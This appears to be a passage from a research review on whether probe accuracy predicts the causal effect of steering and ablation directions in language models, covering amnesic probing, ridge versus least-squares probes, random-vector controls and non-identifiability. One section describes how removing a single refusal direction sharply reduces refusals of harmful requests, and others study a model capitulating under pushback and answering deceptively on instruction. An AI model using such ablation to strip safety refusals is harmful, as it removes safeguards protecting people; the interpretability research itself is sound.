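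Bas and Novak found a correlation of −0.045 between separation and the average rating across 50 behaviours, with a 95% interval from about −0.32 to 0.24. The true correlation could be weakly positive, but the interval excludes a value near 0.7 for whatever they measured. The layer does not explain the disagreement, because Bhattarai and Alhanai found that the signal-to-noise ratio predicted steerability best at layer 15 in the same model.

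One possible explanation is that Bas and Novak did not divide by the variance, since they describe their predictor as the size of the activation difference. In the other study, raw squared length also had almost no correlation (−0.03) in Llama 3.1 8B. But that figure pools all layers. Activations tend to grow longer with depth, while steering in this model works best around layer 13, so pooling probably hides some of the relationship. The rank correlation, which is less sensitive to a few very long vectors, was 0.49, compared with −0.12 for Bas and Novak. The lack of normalization is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation.

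The outcomes also differ, because steerability measures a change and an average rating measures a level. A behaviour that goes from 80 to 85 gets a higher rating than one that goes from 10 to 70, although steering changed the second far more. Ratings also rose and then fell as Bas and Novak increased the multiplier from 1 to 20, and coherence averaged 49 out of 100 under steering, against about 88 with prompting alone. A longer vector causes collapse at a smaller multiplier, so good separation could even lower the average ratings if they include large multipliers. The slope in the multiple-choice studies is calculated from two answer logits at multipliers of at most 1.5, so it does not measure whether the model can still write a sensible paragraph.

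The mix of behaviours may matter too. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) predicted steering from a different statistic, the share of prompts for which a middle layer's activation already gives the right next word when passed directly to the model's output step. Across 24 two-class concepts with matched prompt formats, this share had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the steering effect in five models. Across tasks as different as arithmetic and analogies, the correlation was only 0.18 and not significant. The behaviours in Bas and Novak's study, which include pirates, punctuation and Marie Curie, are at least as varied as those tasks. The study's contrasts also came from differently worded prompts, which in Braun's experiments raised agreement without improving steering.

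It is also unclear what Bas and Novak correlated. They describe the predictor in one passage as the mean activation difference between positive and negative examples, and in another as the difference in *trait expression* between them, which would be a difference between ratings of text. The reported numbers suggest the second reading. A regression slope equals the correlation times the standard deviation of the outcome, divided by that of the predictor. With a slope of −0.055 and a correlation of −0.045, the predictor's standard deviation must be about 0.8 times that of the outcome ratings, which is a similar scale.

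The average ratings of whole categories ranged from 51 to 91, so individual behaviours probably varied by well over 10 points, and the predictor by more than 8 units. That much variation in the predictor is normal for a difference between ratings but large for activations in this model. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, report an average within-class variance of about 0.01 per coordinate at layer 14 of the model's chat version, which over 4,096 coordinates puts a typical activation only about 6 units from its class average. If the predictor was a difference in ratings, the correlation of −0.045 means that prompts which bring out a behaviour more strongly do not give better vectors, and it is not evidence about separation in activation space.

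### An experiment that would decide

The two studies used different statistics, behaviours, prompts and outcomes. An experiment to find out which difference explains the clash would take both sets of behaviours, use Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15, and compute raw length, the signal-to-noise ratio and directional agreement for every vector. It would then measure how much steering changes the answer logits and blind ratings of free text. If normalization explains the clash, the ratio should predict both outcomes and raw length neither. If the choice of outcome explains it, the ratio should predict the logits but not the ratings. Writing the contrasts for each behaviour both as answer letters and as instructions would isolate the effect of the prompts. With fifty behaviours, the experiment would detect a true correlation of 0.4 about 83% of the time.

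The experiment should also make the interventions equal in size across directions. Sadeghi and Becker do this by increasing the strength of each direction until it changes the model's next-word predictions on neutral text by a fixed amount, then comparing the effects on the target behaviour.

They also compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, from the difference of means to a direction that, like a probe, adjusts for the covariance within classes. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the directions that steered best were closer to the difference of means than the direction that worked best as a probe. A researcher who chose among directions for one concept by their AUROC would therefore usually pick the wrong one for steering, even if separation does predict which *concepts* steer well.

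### What the forecast is about

If the experiment confirmed a correlation of 0.76, a researcher with a high signal-to-noise ratio could expect the vector to move the measured behaviour, at least for similar data and the same recipe. This forecast does not depend on what the behaviour is called. The ratio and the steerability both come from the same kind of labelled pairs, so a different feature that tends to occur with the concept and separates the training pairs can also move the answers on the test pairs.

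In the seven safety datasets in Bhattarai and Alhanai's study, each pair contrasts the correct, safe answer to a question with an incorrect, unsafe one. On these datasets the correlation between the signal-to-noise ratio and steerability was 0.77 to 0.90, among the highest in the study. But a vector that represents only correctness could separate these pairs and raise the logits of the safe answers just as well. To find out whether a vector represents safety, researchers would need questions whose correct answer is unsafe, such as requests for dangerous information.

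## Interventions on directions that decode well

Probes that predict a concept equally well can point in different directions. As *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains, researchers have to change the activation along each direction to find out which of them, if any, the model uses.

### Adding, removing and exchanging a component

Let v be a direction of length 1 and h an activation, so that v · h is the activation's score. The three common interventions replace h with

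- adding: h + αv
- removing: h − (v · h)v
- exchanging: h + (v · h′ − v · h)v, where h′ is the activation on another input, called the source

Suppose v is meant to represent a person's birth year, with a score of 2 for someone born in the 1920s and 8 for someone born in the 1980s. Adding 3v raises the first person's score to 5. Removing the component along v sets both scores to 0. Exchanging the two people's components along v gives the first person's activation a score of 8 and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged.

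Adding a multiple of v to the activations tests whether a change along v is enough to produce a behaviour. It doesn't show that the model normally relies on v, because the added change can be larger than any variation that occurs in ordinary text. Removing the component along v tests whether the model needs it. If performance stays the same, the model may have the same information elsewhere. If performance drops, the cause may be other information that was removed with the component.

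Exchanging the two people's scores allows the most specific prediction. The model should now place the first person's birth in the 1980s, so a change in its output is not enough by itself. The new score also occurs naturally, though perhaps not alongside the rest of that activation.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, exchanged whole activation vectors in image transformers that count objects. Exchanging middle-layer activations at the objects' positions strongly affected the count, although a linear probe decoded the count poorly from them. In the last layer, a probe decoded the count accurately from the same positions, but exchanging those activations had no effect. This is probably because such models usually take their answer from a separate summary token, so information that reaches the object positions in the last layer arrives too late to affect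 the answer.

### Removing grammar from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed a grammatical property of each word from BERT's final activations. They used the repeated probing and removal that Kumar and colleagues later criticized, and stopped when new probes did no better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT predicted the words from what was left. In the main test, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any removal was 94%.

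| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed, out of 768 | Word prediction after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
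| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the classic negative example. A probe detected them with 83% to 85% accuracy, against about 59% for guessing, yet removing the boundary information slightly improved word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses this information in earlier layers but no longer uses it in the last one. When they hid the word to be predicted, removal slightly lowered word prediction accuracy, from 57.7% to 56.9% for phrase starts and 56.2% for phrase ends. The negative result therefore applies to the last layer and to words that BERT can see.

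The reported rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance is only 0.09, but with just six properties, the true correlation could be strongly positive or strongly negative. The removals also range from 22 directions to almost the entire space.

The positive results have a similar problem. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for grammatical roles and both sets of part-of-speech tags. In two of the three cases, removing random directions with the original method did more damage than removing the same number of grammatical ones.

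Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then tried mean projection, which removes one direction per class, from the average of all the other classes to the average of that class. This removes only 12 to 45 directions. Word prediction accuracy fell to 79.5% for grammatical roles, 65.4% for the 45 tags and 86.9% for the 12 tags, while removing random directions left it at about 94%. LEACE, a method that provably removes all linear information about a label, gave the same pattern with smaller drops. So BERT seems to use parts of speech, but the effect for the 45 tags is 29 percentage points, compared with the 82 that Elazar and colleagues measured. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not retest phrase boundaries because the data were unavailable.

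To check whether they had removed too much information, both teams also gave the correct labels back to the model and trained it to use them. With mean projection, accuracy returned to about 97% for all three properties. This makes it less likely that the drop came from losing unrelated information, although a newly trained component could have learned to compensate for some of that loss.

### The refusal direction

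Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) give the best-known positive example in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. For each model, they computed many candidate directions by taking the difference between mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at several token positions after the instruction. They chose one by testing on separate instructions how well removing it prevented refusal, how well adding it caused refusal, and how little it otherwise changed the model's behavior.

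"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested a refusal direction in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the activations' component along this direction at every layer and position sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests, such as a question about the benefits of yoga. Removal barely changed scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so it had not broken the models. The two opposite effects together are better evidence than either alone, because general damage is unlikely to explain both.

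Arditi and colleagues selected the refusal direction by its effects, so the success of their interventions doesn't show that well-separated directions usually control behaviour. They also acknowledge that the direction's meaning is unclear and that it might represent harm or danger instead of refusal.

Refusal also involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusing on safety grounds and refusing because the model lacks an ability. The directions were geometrically distinct. Steering along any of them produced a similar trade-off between refusing more requests that should be refused and refusing more that should be answered, but removal experiments showed that several components of refusal remained.

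### Why least squares favours quiet directions

Phrase boundaries and refusal are different concepts, studied in different models, so comparing them doesn't show why one direction has an effect and another has none. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, kept the model, concept and data the same and varied only how they fitted the probe.

They studied regression probes, which predict a number such as a birth year. Ordinary least squares chooses the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors. Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights.

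The difference is easiest to see along the principal components of the activations. Coordinates on different components are uncorrelated across the dataset, so the problem splits into a separate one for each component. Let zⱼ be example j's coordinate on one component and fⱼ its target value, both with their averages subtracted. The weight w on that component minimizes

Σ (wzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

The derivative is 2Σ zⱼ(wzⱼ − fⱼ) + 2λw. Setting it to zero and dividing by the number of examples n gives

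w = cov(z, f) / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov(z, f) is the covariance between the component and the target, and σ² is the component's variance. With λ = 0, this is the least-squares weight. Dividing by the variance makes sense for prediction, because a component that varies little needs a large weight to contribute anything.

The trouble is that in a finite sample, even a component unrelated to the target has some covariance with it by chance, typically about σσ_f/√n, where σ_f is the standard deviation of the target. Its least-squares weight is then about

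σ_f / (σ√n)

which grows without limit as σ approaches zero. Least squares therefore puts large weights on quiet directions, along which the activations hardly vary.

Suppose there are 8,000 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. One component has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.3 with the target, so its covariance with the target is 0.6 and its weight is 0.6/4 = 0.15. Another component is unrelated to the target and has a standard deviation of 0.01. Its covariance with the target, which is due to chance, is about 0.00011, so its weight is about 0.00011/0.0001 = 1.1. The unrelated component gets more than seven times the weight of the useful one, and the probe's direction lies 82 degrees from the useful component.

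The predictions are barely worse, because the useless component changes them by only about 0.01, compared with 0.3 for the useful one. But exchanging two inputs' values along this direction transfers only cos²(82°), or about 2%, of their difference on the useful component. A probe can therefore predict well and still be almost no use for changing the output.

With λ = 10,000, the ridge term λ/n is 1.25. The weight on the useful component falls from 0.15 to 0.11, while the weight on the useless one falls to 0.00009, so the direction now lies almost exactly along the useful component.

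As the ridge penalty λ grows, the regression weights become proportional to each component's covariance with the target, so a component unrelated to the target gets no weight, however large its variance. If the target is a label of +1 or −1 and the two classes are equally common, the vector of covariances is half the difference of means, so a strong penalty turns a regression probe into a difference-of-means probe.

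*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) studies a similar range of regressions, from a linear probe to the difference of means. On Waterbirds, an image dataset, results improved steadily as the regression moved closer to the difference of means, which fits Marks and Tegmark's results for truth directions.

### Two tests with known answers

Emneby and colleagues first tested the theory on a small transformer that predicts symbols generated by a process with three hidden states. An ideal predictor keeps a probability for each state, and these probabilities determine the correct forecast for the next symbol, so the correct output after any intervention is known exactly. The probes read the three probabilities from the activations, and the data contained every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. To intervene, Emneby and colleagues changed each activation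 just enough for the probe to read a different set of probabilities.

Their other test used Llama-2-7B and 8,000 prompts that name a person and end with "was born in 19", so that the next digit gives the decade. At layer 8, they swapped two people's components along a direction, and compared the decade the model predicted with that of the person whose component was swapped in. Earlier studies had shifted the birth year this model gives by changing its activations, so a usable direction was known to exist.

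Emneby and colleagues compared the probes with a direction trained only on the results of interventions. They trained it with distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). DAS adjusts a direction step by step until swapping the component along it produces the right output. For the comparison, they fitted ridge probes with about a dozen penalties and kept the probe with the lowest intervention error. All errors in the table are mean squared errors.

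| Model | Method | Fitting error | Intervention error | Variance along the direction | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.72 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
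| | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

In both models, least squares had the lowest fitting error and almost no effect on the output. For Llama, its intervention error of 13.7 is the same as for no intervention at all, while ridge and DAS roughly halved it. (In the small transformer, each method gives a plane instead of a single direction, and the angle is the larger of the two angles between the planes.)

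The variances explain why exchanges along the least-squares direction have so little effect in Llama. Two people's scores along it typically differ by about 0.2. Because it is nearly perpendicular to the DAS direction, an exchange moves the activation by only about 0.02 along the DAS direction, where two people typically differ by 4. The experiment shows that the natural variation along the least-squares direction has little effect on the output. A much larger push might still change the output, but such values never occur in ordinary use.

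Components that have no effect individually could still have one in combination. To check this, Emneby and colleagues ran DAS in Llama on only the 100 components that least squares weighted most heavily. DAS found no effective direction among them, but these components held only 35% of the probe's squared weight.

In Llama, least squares fitted to 80% of the prompts had an error of 0.05 on those prompts and 0.38 on the held-out rest, while the ridge error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. The least-squares fit was overfitting. With 4,096 coordinates and 8,000 prompts, it would explain about half the variance even if the birth years were random.

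In the small transformer, choosing the penalty by held-out error would have favored least squares over the ridge probe that worked. The least-squares error on new sequences was 0.00043, less than a tenth of the ridge probe's 0.0049, but intervening on the least-squares direction still had no effect. The low-variance components of that direction must carry slight regularities that recur in new sequences without influencing the output.

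A single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight, which may be an artifact of rounding error. A variance that small is close to the limits of computer arithmetic, and the activations come from a normalization step that can leave one direction with no variation apart from rounding error. But rounding is unlikely to explain the whole result, because DAS also found nothing effective among the seven components that held over 99.9% of the weight.

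In Llama, the variance along the effective ridge direction was 3.83. The top principal component had a variance of 25,570, but the ridge probe made little use of it, so the ridge result doesn't mean that the model uses whatever varies most. Most components seem to have little to do with birth year. Only 120 of the 4,096 had a covariance with it more than three standard errors from zero, and chance alone would produce about 11.

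The agreement between ridge and DAS is the most informative part of the study. DAS should do well at interventions because it is trained on them. Each ridge probe was fit only to activations and birth years, and interventions were used only to choose among a dozen penalties. Yet the chosen probe had a cosine of about 0.9 with the DAS direction in both models, whereas two random directions in Llama would be almost perpendicular.

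Even so, the best single direction left about half of the intervention error in Llama, so it controls only part of the model's answer. The theory proves that least squares is prone to this failure, but it doesn't prove that ridge regression will find the directions a model uses. It also covers only regression on numbers, while most probes are logistic classifiers. The study includes only one language model.

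### Capitulation under pushback

A similar question arises when researchers apply the same recipe to different models. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, asked models trivia questions, objected to the answers and recorded whether the models abandoned correct ones. They used four kinds of objection, each in five wordings, including an appeal to an expert and an expression of disappointment.

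For each of eight models, the researchers computed the difference of means between cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer and cases in which it kept its original answer. They compared only cases that shared a question, so question difficulty could not explain the difference. They then measured AUROC on held-out questions. Before collecting data, they had decided that a usable direction must reach an AUROC of at least 0.70 and beat shuffled labels.

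No model below 7 billion parameters reached 0.70, while the three larger models did. Aamir and Bin Adil then removed the direction from every layer of three models and tested them on separate questions:

| Model | AUROC | Wrong switches before removal | Change after removal, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
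| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Removing the direction from Qwen2.5-7B prevented about a quarter of the wrong switches without making the model more evasive. Removal had no clear effect in the other two models, even though the direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B also beat shuffled labels. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that probe quality predicts causal relevance and statistical significance does not.

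Three models are very little evidence that removing a direction with a higher AUROC has a larger effect. If AUROC had nothing to do with the effect, the model with the highest AUROC would still show the largest reduction one time in three. Removal also had a slightly larger effect in the model with the lowest AUROC than in the middle one. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes a reduction of 4.8 points, so its direction might work just as well as the one in the 7B model. The difference between those two models is 2.7 points, about the same as its standard error. Only the difference from Llama is larger than chance would easily produce, and Llama differs from Qwen in many ways besides AUROC.

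Llama's result also has a technical problem. The software used for the removal experiment made the model repeat itself in 13% of replies, with or without the removal, compared with less than 1% in ordinary runs. The AUROCs are based on 61 to 84 questions per model and are reported without confidence intervals, so even the ranking of 0.710 and 0.778 is uncertain.

The wording of the objections may also contribute to the AUROCs. Each question appeared only once with each kind of objection, so every comparison between a switch and a non-switch also compared two kinds of objection. In the larger models, many attention heads in the first layer already separated the two outcomes, although heads that early can compute little beyond which words the prompt contains. But directions computed within a single kind of objection had cosines of 0.28 to 0.81 with the main direction, so wording is probably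 not the whole explanation.

Aamir and Bin Adil planned a removal test for every model that reached an AUROC of 0.70, but postponed the one for Qwen2.5-14B because of its cost. That model's AUROC was 0.720, so they predict removal will have no effect. The experiment would be a useful test of the claim, but a null result could equally come from low statistical power, because this model switched to a wrong answer less often than any other.

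If the claim holds at all, it holds only for directions made with the same method. Within a single model, Emneby and colleagues found that the probe with the best fit had the least effect, and Sadeghi and Becker found that the best directions for classification were rarely the best for steering.

### Features of the probe and features of the model

A probe's direction may combine parts that affect the output with parts that do not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried to separate these parts in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used Bürger and colleagues' general truth direction, which distinguished true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 while the model was instructed to answer deceptively.

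They used a sparse autoencoder to approximate each activation as a sum of features, Σ fᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how active it is. The probe's score is then approximately Σ fᵢ(w · dᵢ), where w is the probe's direction. They ranked 16,384 features by their alignment with the probe, |w · dᵢ|, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to a small change in each feature. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common. Chance would give fewer than one, so the rankings are weakly related.

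Tiwari and colleagues then removed 16 features at a time and counted how many answers changed. They also measured the relative shift in the probe's score.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score, counting activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
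| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the whole truth direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the model uses it to some extent. The features high in both rankings accounted for much of this effect but barely changed the probe's score, while the most aligned features changed the score much more but accounted for little of the effect. On statements not used for the rankings, removing the features high in both rankings changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for an equal number of features high only in the probe's ranking, so the difference persists but is smaller.

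Part of this contrast comes from the selection method, because the shared features had to have a high estimated effect on the answer. But selecting features by sensitivity alone worked poorly, perhaps because a small change in a feature can greatly affect the answer even if the feature is rarely active.

Tiwari and colleagues found the set of features with the greatest effect by identifying which ones produce the probe's score on real statements, taking both alignment and activity into account. They did not use the sensitivity ranking for this set. Like a quiet component in a regression probe, a highly aligned feature can have a large weight and still contribute little because it hardly varies.

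The choice of penalty also matters here, as it does in regression. Tiwari and colleagues trained a logistic probe with four penalty settings, including no penalty, and it classified at least 98% of its training statements correctly each time. But the 30 features with the largest weights under the strongest penalty were almost entirely different from the top 30 without a penalty. Tiwari and colleagues used Bürger and colleagues' direction for their main analysis because computing it doesn't require choosing a penalty.

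Removing the shared features did not make the model more honest. In a test with 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features seem to push the model towards saying "True". The results come from one model, one layer and one autoencoder.

### Near-perfect probes with opposite results

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied models trained on both text and images. They took the difference between average text and image representations as a direction and removed it while the models answered text-only questions. In one task, the models had to determine whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, and in another they had to evaluate a logical expression.

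In the model Chameleon-7B, removing the direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy on the navigation task by 27.6 percentage points and raised it on the logic task by 5.6 points. In BAGEL, a model with separate routes for understanding and generating images, removing the direction for the understanding route did not harm navigation more than logic.

Probe accuracy would not have predicted this difference. A probe on the full activation distinguished navigation prompts from logic prompts with 100% accuracy in Chameleon and at least 99.9% in BAGEL, at every layer. But these figures mean little because one task uses words like "left" and "forward" and the other uses "True" and "and".

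Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained probes on navigation prompts alone. The probes' accuracy at decoding whether the path ended ahead of or behind the start was 84% in Chameleon and 83% in BAGEL, compared with 67% for guessing. Their accuracy at decoding whether it ended unusually far away was 66% in Chameleon and 78% in BAGEL, compared with 50% for guessing. By these fairer tests, BAGEL represents the route about as well as Chameleon or better, yet removing BAGEL's text–image direction has no selective effect.

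The comparison is limited because the intervention removed the text–image direction rather than the directions the full probes had learned. Along the text–image direction, the two tasks were separable with 100% accuracy in Chameleon but only 73% in BAGEL. The intervention also removed only 30% of the component in BAGEL, compared with all of it in Chameleon. The comparison therefore shows that information can be easy to decode from an activation without being carried by the direction under test. It does not show that a single direction can decode almost perfectly and have no causal effect, as the least-squares probe's direction does in the small transformer.

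In a third model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the text–image direction decoded poorly, but removing it had a large effect on one task. At layer 8, the direction separated navigation from logic prompts with only 54% accuracy, while random directions averaged 83%. Removing it lowered accuracy on questions about coloured objects from 82% to about 7% and slightly raised accuracy on a logic puzzle. The probe and the intervention used different tasks, and removal hardly affected navigation in this model, so the low probe accuracy may only mean that the probe tested for the wrong distinction.

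## What a successful intervention leaves undecided

Changing an activation along a direction can show that the direction affects the output, but not that the model relies on it in ordinary use, that no other direction would work as well, or that the direction's name is right. A failed intervention is ambiguous too, because other parts of the model can make up for what it removes.

### Random directions

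Adding any long enough vector to a model's activations disturbs the model, and the disturbance can look like control over a behaviour. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had OLMo-3.1-32B write long stories and trained a probe to predict whether the next event would be "social", meaning it changes relations between characters. While the model wrote new stories, they added the probe's direction at one layer, subtracted it, or added a random perpendicular vector of the same length. Another language model labelled the events in 100 stories per condition. Without steering, about 40% of the events were social. The table shows the change in this share in percentage points. Steering strength is measured in standard deviations of the naturally occurring scores along the probe's direction.

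| Vector | Strength 16 | Strength 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe direction, added | +17.1 | +26.1 |
| Probe direction, subtracted | −24.4 | −32.7 |
| Random vector, added | −6.6 | −7.8 |

The random vector had about a quarter of the effect of subtracting the probe direction, and the 95% intervals for its effect excluded zero at both strengths.

The probe direction passes a matched-norm control, which is a comparison with random vectors of equal length. Its effect differs clearly from that of the random vector, whether the vectors are added or subtracted. But the intervals show how precisely the effect of this one random vector was measured on 100 stories, not how much the effects of other random vectors would differ from it. A comparison with a single random vector cannot give a p-value below 0.5, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 random vectors. Jung and colleagues call their single vector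 a limited control.

Both adding and subtracting the direction also helps separate a directional effect, which reverses with the sign, from a general disturbance, which does not. Half the difference between the two resulting changes estimates the directional effect, and half their sum estimates the disturbance. For the probe direction at strength 16, these are 20.7 and −3.6 points, so most of the effect is directional. In a pilot with Gemma-4-31B at strength 8, adding the direction changed the share by −11.7 points and subtracting it by −13.9. This gives a directional effect of only 1.1 points and a disturbance of −12.8. Most of these stories were incoherent.

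Random vectors of the same length left Gemma's stories coherent, so vectors of equal length can disturb the model by different amounts. Sadeghi and Becker's method gives a fairer comparison because it matches directions by how much they change predictions on neutral text.

The control in *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) has a similar problem. *Angular Steering* rotates activations within a plane that contains a refusal direction. As a control, it rotates them within a random plane, which had little or no effect on refusal in five of six models. But a rotation can move an activation by at most twice the length of its component in the plane, and in 4,096 dimensions a random plane typically captures only 2.2% of an activation's length. The random rotations may have had little effect because they barely changed the activations.

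Random directions become much more effective when the strength depends on the input. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, replace each activation h with

h + (c · h + b)d

where d is a fixed direction, and training sets the vector c and the number b at each layer. They trained these on ten prompts with the desired responses for each of 11 tasks, such as step-by-step reasoning and translation. The table gives average accuracy on new prompts, with concept directions taken from probes.

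| Direction | Strength | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Fixed | 65.1% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Random | Fixed | 32.0% | 24.7% | 35.6% |
| Concept | Input-dependent | 86.5% | 83.6% | 88.0% |
| Random | Input-dependent | 72.4% | 63.1% | 65.6% |

In Qwen, a random direction with input-dependent strength did better than the concept direction with a fixed strength. Even changing a single neuron at each layer gave 64.0%. In Llama-3.1-8B, training fits 4,097 parameters at each of 32 layers, about 131,000 in all. With these parameters, the intervention can detect what the response requires and pass it on through almost any direction that later layers respond to. The random directions themselves carried much less information about the concepts. Averaged over layers, they detected the concepts with 67% accuracy in this model, compared with 95% for the concept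 directions.

Concept directions still steered better than random ones on average, so the choice of direction mattered. But a trained intervention's success is evidence for a direction only to the extent that it exceeds what random directions achieve with the same training.

### Vectors that work equally well

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that infinitely many vectors have the same effect as any given steering vector, so the effect cannot reveal which one represents the concept. Their proof starts from a linear approximation. If o(h) is the list of logits that follows from activation h, then for small α

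o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each logit changes with each coordinate of the activation. If a nonzero vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so adding any multiple of v₀ to the steering vector v would leave the output unchanged.

The algebra is correct, but such a v₀ may not exist. The Jacobian J has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each activation coordinate, so Jv₀ = 0 is typically a system of 50,000 equations in a few thousand unknowns, and its only solution is normally zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that the rank of J could equal the number of coordinates, which would leave no null space, but argue that its effective rank is much lower.

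Their measurements do not establish this. They computed the covariance of the activations on 200 prompts and found between 57 and 63 substantial dimensions out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. But 200 points span at most 199 dimensions after centring, so at least 95% of the dimensions would show no variance in any model of this width. Covariance also measures how much the activations vary along a direction, while the proof concerns how much the output changes when the activations are pushed along it. Venkatesh and Kurapath say they did not verify that the two coincide.

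The proof also requires one v₀ that works for every prompt, although the Jacobian depends on the prompt. If each prompt's null space took up 90% of the dimensions and these null spaces were unrelated, ten prompts would be enough to leave no direction common to all of them. Real Jacobians share the model's weights, so their null spaces would overlap more than that, but how much more has to be measured.

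Models such as GPT-2 have an exact, shared null direction because their normalization steps subtract the average of the coordinates. Adding the same number to every coordinate therefore does not change the output. Llama and Qwen normalize without subtracting the average, so this example does not apply to them.

If the null space is only approximate, v and v + v₀ give slightly different outputs, and more sensitive measurements can detect the difference. Venkatesh and Kurapath tested adding a random perpendicular vector as long as v. In Qwen2.5-3B, steering with v moved the logits by a distance of 44 to 113, depending on the trait, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them a further 41 to 118, so it was far from a null direction. In Llama, its effect was 54% to 84% as large as v's.

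They emphasize that steering with v and with v + v₀ produces logits that are closer together than those from steering with v and with an unrelated random vector. Geometry alone would produce this. If v, v₀ and the random vector all have the same length, and the random vector is perpendicular to v, then the random vector is √2 times that length away from v, while v + v₀ is only that length away. The expected ratio of the two logit distances is therefore 1/√2 = 0.71 even if the output responds equally to every direction, and the ratios in Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73.

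In other tests, classifiers rated the steered text for traits such as formality and politeness. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 changed the ratings by 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. Steering Llama with a difference of means and with a principal component also gave similar sentiment ratings, although the cosine between the two vectors was −0.54. Two vectors that both had little effect would also give similar ratings, so interpreting this result requires knowing each vector's effect relative to unsteered text.

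A weaker version of the conclusion holds. Steering studies often judge success by one average score, such as a politeness rating. To a linear approximation, that score depends only on how far the activations move along one direction. In a 4,096-dimensional activation space, movement within the 4,095 dimensions perpendicular to that direction leaves the score unchanged. Many vectors therefore get the same score even if each gives different logits. This agrees with Braun's finding that nearly perpendicular vectors from different prompts can steer the same behaviour. Measuring more outputs narrows the set of vectors that match on all of them.

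### Dormant pathways

Swapping the component along a direction can create a causal effect that the model does not normally have, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023).

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first varies with the concept but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second determines the output but is always 0 in ordinary use, so it is dormant. Input A gives (4, 0) and input B gives (−4, 0). The table shows what happens when parts of A's activation replace the corresponding parts of B's.

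| Part exchanged | B's activation afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−4, 0) | 0 |
| First coordinate | (4, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−4, 0) | 0 |
| Both coordinates | (4, 0) | 0 |
| Component along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 4) | 4 |

The scores of A and B along (1, 1)/√2 differ only because of the disconnected coordinate. But exchanging the scores changes both coordinates, which activates the dormant one. Because distributed alignment search (DAS) chooses directions by their effect on the output, it could select (1, 1)/√2.

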